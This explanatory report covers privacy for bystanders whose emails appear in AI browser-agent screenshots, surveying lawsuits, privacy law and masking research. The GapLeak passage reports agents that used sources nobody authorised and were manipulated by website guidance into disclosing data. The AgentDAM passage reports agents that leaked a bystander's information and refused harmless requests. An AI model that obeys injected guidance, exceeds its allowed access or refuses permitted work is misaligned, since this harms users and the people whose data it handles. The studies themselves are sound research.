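The plaintiffs were two Google users, not people who had written to them. Wen, a lawyer who writes for the blog Inside Class Actions, explains that they described what Gemini "could have" accessed but didn't identify any data it did access. That wasn't enough to show the concrete harm that a federal court requires. The judge also saw no immediate threat of future harm, because the plaintiffs could turn the features off.

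The woman with the diagnosis can't turn off her friend's agent, so the second point wouldn't apply to her. The first would be a serious obstacle unless her friend showed her the session. With the screenshot, she could identify exactly what the provider had received.

Her claim would also involve more sensitive information than many online tracking cases. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, an article in a University of Maine law journal, argues that *Popa*, a later ruling on standing, undermines suits like *Ambriz*. But the court in *Popa* found no sufficient injury in routine tracking that hadn't collected embarrassing or otherwise private information, and a diagnosis is plainly private. California state courts aren't bound by the federal rule on standing, so some plaintiffs may prefer to sue there.

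A federal claim can also fail because of the ordinary-business exemption, which Google couldn't use in the Gmail litigation. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a patient sued because RingCentral, a phone service, used AI to transcribe and summarise calls to dental clinics. In January 2026, an Illinois federal court held that this analysis was essential to the service RingCentral sold and therefore part of its ordinary business. Farley and Saladrigas say the court would have reached the same result even under the narrower reading of the exemption.

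An agent's provider could make a similar argument about screenshots, since the product doesn't work without them. But the exemption is for services that let people send or receive communications, and a company whose agent opens mail held by somebody else may not qualify. It would also be harder to argue that training on the mail is essential to a task such as finding a flight.

| Case | What the tool allegedly read or heard | Latest reported stage |
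|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Customer service calls | Allowed to proceed, February 2025 |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Pizza orders by phone | Allowed to proceed, August 2025 |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Customer service calls | Allowed to proceed, November 2025 |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Calls to dental clinics | Federal claim dismissed without prejudice, January 2026 |
| *Thele v. Google* | Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed with permission to amend, July 2026 |
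| *Khan v. Figma* | Customers' content, used for training | Recent filing as of May 2026 |
| *Saucedo v. Sharp Healthcare* and *Stewart v. Kurien* | Conversations during medical visits | Recent filings in California state court as of May 2026 |

None of these cases involves an agent that takes screenshots of a browser. Most successful plaintiffs so far were on live phone calls, which avoids the delivery problem.

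### State privacy statutes and health data

State privacy statutes resemble European law more closely, but they give bystanders less protection. The California Consumer Privacy Act protects state residents whether or not they are a company's customers. It treats the contents of an email as sensitive unless the company is the intended recipient. The woman could therefore ask a large provider what data it holds about her, but the provider might have as much trouble finding her data in her friend's account as it would in Europe.

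Her right to deletion is narrower. California's statute covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, but the provider collected her email from her friend. Virginia's statute also covers data "obtained about" a person. Neither statute lets her sue over an ordinary agent session. California allows private claims under its statute only for certain data breaches, and Virginia leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

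HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't cover her email, because her friend isn't a healthcare provider. It covers a patient's record at a clinic, and a supplier that handles such records normally has to sign a business associate agreement.

Anthropic excludes Claude in Chrome from that agreement (copy of 29 November 2026), so a receptionist who uses it on a patient's record could put the clinic in breach of HIPAA. The patient can complain to the federal health department but can't sue under HIPAA itself.

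The exclusion doesn't apply to every Anthropic product that takes screenshots. According to Anthropic (copy of 25 November 2026), the computer use tool for developers is eligible for coverage, but the similar browser use tool isn't. Anthropic's API normally rejects requests from a HIPAA-enabled organisation if they include an ineligible feature, but it doesn't block the browser tool. A developer who relies on error messages could therefore send patient records through that tool without realising it isn't eligible.

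Patients may have stronger claims under state law. In the two California cases over medical visits, the plaintiffs allege that AI tools recorded confidential conversations between doctors and patients without consent. They rely on the state's medical confidentiality law as well as its wiretapping law. They also allege that the tools' notes falsely stated that patients had agreed to be recorded.

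## Technical ways to keep bystanders' data out of session records

Most of a bystander's legal rights in Europe and the United States help her only after a provider has her data. Technical measures can protect her earlier. If the agent never opens the user's list of messages, or the user's computer hides a bystander's diagnosis before sending a screenshot, the provider has no copy to store or review. But the software has to guess in advance what the task will need, and a wrong guess can expose someone's data or stop the agent from working.

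### Limiting where the agent can go

The simplest measure is to keep the agent off certain websites. In its manual mode, Claude in Chrome lets the user allow all actions on a website, allow a single action, or refuse, according to Anthropic (copy of 12 November 2026). Users can review and withdraw standing permissions in the extension's settings. On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can set an allowlist, which restricts Claude to approved sites, or a blocklist, which keeps it off particular sites even if an employee has permitted them.

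An allowlist is safer for bystanders than a blocklist. If a clinic allows only its suppliers' ordering pages, Claude can't open a new patient portal until somebody approves it. With a blocklist, Claude can open the portal until somebody remembers to block it.

Both controls apply to whole sites, so they work poorly for email. The friend's flight confirmation and the woman's diagnosis are on the same site, so the friend has to allow both or neither.

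An email connector can return only messages from a particular airline, but that limit has to be built into the connector. If the agent is only told to look at airline emails, it can still open the rest of the inbox when its first search finds nothing.

*GapLeak* describes agents that lacked a piece of information and turned to sources the user hadn't authorised. Manipulated guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they had collected. Telling the agents to use as little access as possible only partly reduced the disclosure, and they completed fewer tasks. They could still reach the more sensitive sources. A connector that can't list the inbox would remove that access, but it also couldn't be used to find out which messages need a reply.

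### Apps that block screen capture

An app can also block the capture of its own window. The best-known example is Signal, which did this in response to Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the screen so users can search their past activity. Microsoft says these images stay on the computer, unlike screenshots that an agent sends to a provider. But Recall creates a similar problem for people who message its users, because the recipient's computer could keep an image of a message that the sender had set to disappear.

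In May 2025, the encrypted messaging service Signal turned on a "Screen security" setting by default in its Windows 11 app. The setting makes Signal's window appear blank in screenshots, using the same kind of protection that stops people from copying films from a streaming service. Signal said it resorted to this because Microsoft gave app developers no specific way to keep their apps out of Recall. Signal warned that the setting could interfere with accessibility tools such as screen readers, and let users turn it off.

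Signal's default setting protects the sender on the recipient's computer, even if she doesn't know whether the recipient uses Recall and the recipient doesn't think of her. Site controls and careful prompts depend on the user remembering that the screen shows other people's data.

The same setting should also blank Signal's window in ordinary screenshots that an agent takes of a Windows desktop. It probably wouldn't stop software that reads a window's text through accessibility functions. It also doesn't stop plugins that retrieve messages without displaying them, such as ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages. An ordinary web page can't turn on this protection, so a webmail service can't easily copy Signal. In a cloud browser, the provider controls both the browser and the screenshots, and the correspondent's app can't control either.

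Blocking the whole email window would also prevent the agent from reading any of the user's messages. It would be more useful for the app to mark individual messages as private and leave its buttons and the open thread visible, but the agent's software would have to follow those marks.

### Cropping and masking on the user's device

Cropping needs the least sophisticated software. On an email page, a developer who runs the capture loop could send the model only the open message and leave out the inbox list beside it. The program would then have to convert the model's click coordinates to full-screen coordinates. Cropping predictably removes everyone's data in the excluded area, including data a detector would have missed. But it works only if the developer knows the page's layout and bystanders' data is in a separate area from what the agent needs.

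Masking can remove a single name from a screenshot and leave the rest of the page visible. Software on the user's device first finds the text through optical character recognition (OCR) and locates pictures such as profile photographs. It then classifies each item to separate what may need masking, such as a person's name, from what can stay, such as a button label. It covers the items that need masking or replaces them with labels such as "Person 1", then sends the altered screenshot to the provider. If the model returns an instruction to write to Person 1, the software restores the real name on the device before typing it.

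The restoring step fails easily when the same information is written in different ways. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that appears in full on one screen and as "5th Ave." and "Apt. 24B" in separate places on the next. Software that looks for exact repeats would treat these as unrelated, or miss one. PrivacyGuard keeps a record on the device that links the different versions to one label. The model can then have part of the address, such as the city, entered into a form without seeing it.

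In two sets of results on 30 Android tasks that required a hidden value, agents completed 17 and 20 tasks with this method, compared with 8 and 7 when the software recognised only exact repeats. Even then, agents left at least a third of the tasks unfinished.

PrivacyGuard completely covered 91% of the personal items in Yuan and Li's English test screenshots and 92% in the Chinese ones. On PrivScreen, a set of screenshots from outside the project, it covered 86%. The best of the three rival systems, using the same recognised text, covered 56%, 50% and 67% respectively.

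PrivacyGuard looks for names, phone numbers, email addresses, organisations, postal addresses and certain numbers. It doesn't look for faces or illnesses, so it would probably replace the woman's name but leave the diagnosis in the subject line visible. That may still be reasonable, since participants in Guo and colleagues' experiment were far more willing to accept a message that identified nobody.

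General-purpose models are much worse at finding private items in a screenshot than at telling whether it contains any. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models on screenshots from a collection of 4,080, taken during 241 real agent sessions. On Android, the models averaged 89% at judging whether a screenshot contained anything private, but they found only 53% of the private items. On desktop computers, the averages were 63% and 13.5%.

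The strict scoring required a model to get both the text and its position nearly right, so some of the misses would still have masked part of a name. But the drop from phone to desktop matters for browser agents, because a desktop inbox shows far more people's data on one screen.

Masks also make it harder for agents to click in the right place. In a test on 970 Android screenshots, black boxes over private areas reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's click accuracy from 97% to 71%. Wang and colleagues suggest having a remote model plan from the masked screenshot while software on the device finds the exact spot to click.

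Speed is less of an obstacle. In *WebPII*, Zhao (2026) trained a detector that finds personal information in a web screenshot in about 20 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor. It scored 0.753 on a standard measure of detection, compared with 0.357 for the best method that extracted the text first. The measure combines missed items with false alarms, so the score doesn't mean that the detector found 75% of the personal information.

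The training pages were artificial copies of shopping sites, which include some bystander data, such as gift messages that name the giver and the recipient. These sites put addresses in labelled fields, but a friend can mention an address anywhere in an email.

### The chance that nobody slips through

Even a good detector will usually miss somebody. Suppose an inbox shows 20 messages, each with a sender's name and a subject line, so the software should hide 40 items. If it hides each one with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, it has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of hiding them all, and on average it leaves two visible.

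The same list might appear beside the open thread in five screenshots. If the software makes independent errors each time, it has 200 chances to miss an item, and the probability of hiding everything falls to about 1 in 29,000. About nine of the 40 items would be visible in at least one screenshot.

| Chance of hiding each item | All 40 hidden in one screenshot | All 40 hidden in five, with independent errors |
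|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 91% | 2% | Almost zero |
| 95% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 82% |

The first two rows use PrivacyGuard's lowest and second-lowest screenshot results. They illustrate the scale of the problem but don't predict how PrivacyGuard would perform on a real inbox, where errors wouldn't be independent.

In practice, detection errors tend to come in groups. A detector that misses a name in one screenshot will probably miss it again if the pixels haven't changed, so five identical screenshots may be no worse than one. The software can also store each name it finds and look for it in every later screenshot, although it can't take back a screenshot it has already sent.

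Errors can also cluster within a screenshot. At the extreme, a detector might work perfectly on 95% of inboxes and fail completely on the other 5%, perhaps because it doesn't recognise the mail program. The chance of hiding all 40 items would then be 95% instead of 13%, but the average number exposed would still be two, because one session in twenty would expose all 40. Reporting only the average would conceal this difference.

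If the software handles someone's name badly, it may leak their data every time, and its average leakage rate will understate their risk. One of the rival systems in Yuan and Li's tests had a leakage rate of 19% on English screenshots and 57% on Chinese ones.

A single miss can also undo earlier masking. If the software labels a woman "Person 3" in four screenshots but leaves her name visible in the fifth, anyone who can match the name to the label can identify her in all five. Using a new label in each screenshot would prevent that, but then the agent couldn't tell that the person who wrote an email was the same person listed in a calendar entry.

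### Deciding which people the task needs

Even a perfect detector of personal data would have to leave a landlord's message visible when a tenant wants the agent to reply to it. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to decide what must stay visible for the task before a phone agent's screenshot reaches a remote model.

CAPED first turns the request into a short list of the apps, people or items the task needs. If the request is to send a beach photo to Bob, the list contains Bob and the photo. This step runs on the user's side because the request itself may name someone. What CAPED hides on each screen then depends on the kind of app. It leaves a settings page alone, hides the pictures in a photo gallery, and hides both text and pictures in a messaging app. It then uncovers whatever matches the list, using a local image model to check the pictures.

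Shen and colleagues planted private facts in the apps for 28 tasks and measured how many of the facts irrelevant to the task a judging model could infer from all of a session's screenshots. Health, financial and legal facts counted three times as much as a simple clue to someone's identity. In successful runs without protection, the weighted leakage was 77%. CAPED reduced it to 27% with no loss of success on those tasks.

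Replacing only names and other text barely helped, leaving leakage at 75%. In one task, an agent was shopping for sunglasses on a page that also recommended pregnancy and baby products, and text replacement left those recommendations in place. A version that hid private areas without first working out what the task needed leaked 3%, but it finished 9 of the 28 tasks.

The nine tasks in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos are the closest to the friend's session, and CAPED reduced leakage much less there, from 43% to 35%. The agent had to choose among emails and file names that were themselves the private information, so CAPED could hide fewer of them. Nine tasks are too few for a precise figure, but the result is a reason not to expect the 27% average in a real inbox.

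CAPED also made the agent less successful at ordinary tasks. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, its success rate fell from 66.4% to 55.2%. Shen and colleagues examined the 19 tasks that only the unprotected agent had finished and attributed seven of the failures to CAPED's effect on the session. The others seemed to involve faults in the test environment or failures that the agent could avoid on another attempt. CAPED added about 2.3 seconds to each step, for a total of nearly 11 seconds, and the prototype ran on a separate computer, not a phone.

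Open-ended requests caused much of the remaining leakage. "Find my latest receipt" doesn't name a sender, so CAPED has to uncover more of the app. A request to find every email that needs an answer would expose even more. CAPED also treats an unfamiliar app as public, which keeps the agent working but leaves everyone whose data appears in that app unprotected.

Another approach is to ask the user when the software is unsure. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs on the user's side and decides whether to allow a screenshot, mask parts of it or ask first. The program learns from the user's corrections. The researchers point out that asking a remote model what to hide would defeat the purpose, because the model would already have the unmasked screenshot.

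In a test with 832 invented cases, MaskClaw raised the share of correct decisions from 53% to 72%. A program that always masked would also have scored 53%, because masking was the right answer in 438 of the cases. When MaskClaw asks a question, it asks the user rather than the person whose information is on the screen.

### Relying on the agent's restraint

A provider could instead send the agent everything and tell it to use only what the task requires. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents do this, using 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. Each task came with an invented chat, email thread or set of notes that contained both useful information and sensitive facts the agent should have left out.

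In one task, the user wanted a comment on a proposed code change, based on a conversation that also mentioned the upcoming absence of a colleague, Rachel. The agent approved the change and mentioned Rachel's absence in the comment, making a bystander's information visible to everyone who could read the page.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues gave agents privacy instructions and worked examples to keep facts irrelevant to the task out of their actions. An agent using GPT-4o then kept them out in 92% of tasks, up from 64%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 46% to 42%. Anthropic's computer-use agent improved from 90% to 94%, while its completion rate fell from 35% to 31%. Completion rates fell partly because agents refused harmless requests, such as commenting on a post.

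These models are old, and newer ones may be more discreet. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that a model's answers about discretion predict its behavior. When GPT-4o was only asked whether it should share the sensitive facts, it answered correctly about 92% of the time, but it acted accordingly far less often without the extra instructions.

AgentDAM measures what an agent writes, so a perfect score wouldn't reduce what the session record holds. An agent that leaves the news about Rachel out of its comment hides it from the comment's readers, but the model has already received it. Keeping the news from the provider requires masking it or giving the agent a source that doesn't include it.

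### Masking and deleting after capture

Once the provider has a screenshot, it can still limit how long it keeps the image and who can see it. It could delete each screenshot when the agent finishes and keep only the list of actions. Zero data retention (ZDR), available to some business customers, goes further, though a few technical traces remain for a short time. OpenAI (copy of 23 November 2026) may keep encrypted data derived from a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, and it stores responses from background tasks for roughly ten minutes. Because both are kept so briefly, they would be of little use to a reviewer who wanted to look through an inbox a month later.

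A provider that wants to keep screenshots can mask them first. *MobileRL* (2025), a paper on training phone agents, describes software that detects faces, QR codes and text in screenshots and replaces sensitive details with labels before storage. The project kept no unmasked copies of the material it collected.

Masking bystanders' data after the session doesn't affect the task, because the agent has already used the original screenshots. The provider can run a slower and better detector than a phone could, and check the result against the whole session instead of one screenshot at a time. It can also do this on consumer accounts without asking users to install anything. Bystanders have to trust the provider to mask their data properly, since the unmasked screenshots reached its servers, but the people who later review or train on the session wouldn't need to see bystanders' names.

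### Safety review that staff can't read

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are both designed to keep session content for safety checks while limiting access by the companies' own employees. Both systems check for misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | The customer's own storage, or OpenAI's servers | Cloud storage the customer can choose to control |
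| Who holds the keys | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer can manage its own |
| What happens after a flag | OpenAI receives the category and severity; the customer receives the full alert | The customer receives the flag; review by Anthropic's staff isn't required |
| Latest status | OpenAI's developer documentation describes it (23 November 2026) | Phased introduction from autumn 2026 (24 November 2026) |

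OpenAI previewed its system on 19 August 2026 and planned to begin rolling it out in September. By late November, its documentation described two forms. In one, customers who want to keep ZDR have to set up storage they control. In the other, called Private Retention, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes them from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

OpenAI says that under Private Retention it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, rather than everything. The policy covers the interface developers use for computer-use agents, so the sample could include a screenshot of a client's email that was never flagged. OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images also applies, and a person may review those images.

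Anthropic's system keeps the 30-day requirement for its most capable models but lets the customer hold the data. In late November, Anthropic still described most of this system as yet to come. In the meantime, Anthropic may change or withdraw the temporary zero data retention (ZDR) option for its Fable models, and customers who use that option are still subject to Anthropic's immediate safety classifiers and usage rules.

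Moving the data or the keys doesn't stop the provider's software from reading the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis published after the two announcements, points out that a program has to decrypt a prompt to scan it, wherever the prompt is stored. At the time, neither company had published an independent audit. It was also unclear whether someone suing the provider could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers.

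For a bank's client, the customer-controlled version is still an improvement. The bank already has her email, so keeping the log in the bank's storage doesn't give a new company's staff a readable copy. The provider also has no stored copy that a data breach or dishonest contractor could expose.

However, new people inside the bank may see her email, such as a security analyst investigating an unrelated flag. To that extent, a reviewer at the bank replaces one at the provider. People's names stay in the log whoever holds it, so the bank would also need to mask the log and show the analyst only the screenshots that relate to the flag.

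Neither system covers the friend's session on a personal plan. Customer-held storage would be hard to extend to her, because a fraudster with the same subscription could delete the evidence. It would be easier to adapt encrypted storage on the provider's servers, with automated review that reports only category and severity. This would cost the provider money and make mistakes harder to correct, since no employee could check the session for classifier errors.

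OpenAI lets business customers share the relevant content when they appeal. If the friend did that after a mistaken suspension, she might give a reviewer the screenshot that showed the woman's diagnosis. But nobody would be waiting for an agent to click, so her device could take as long as it needed to mask the other names, and she could check the result before sending it.
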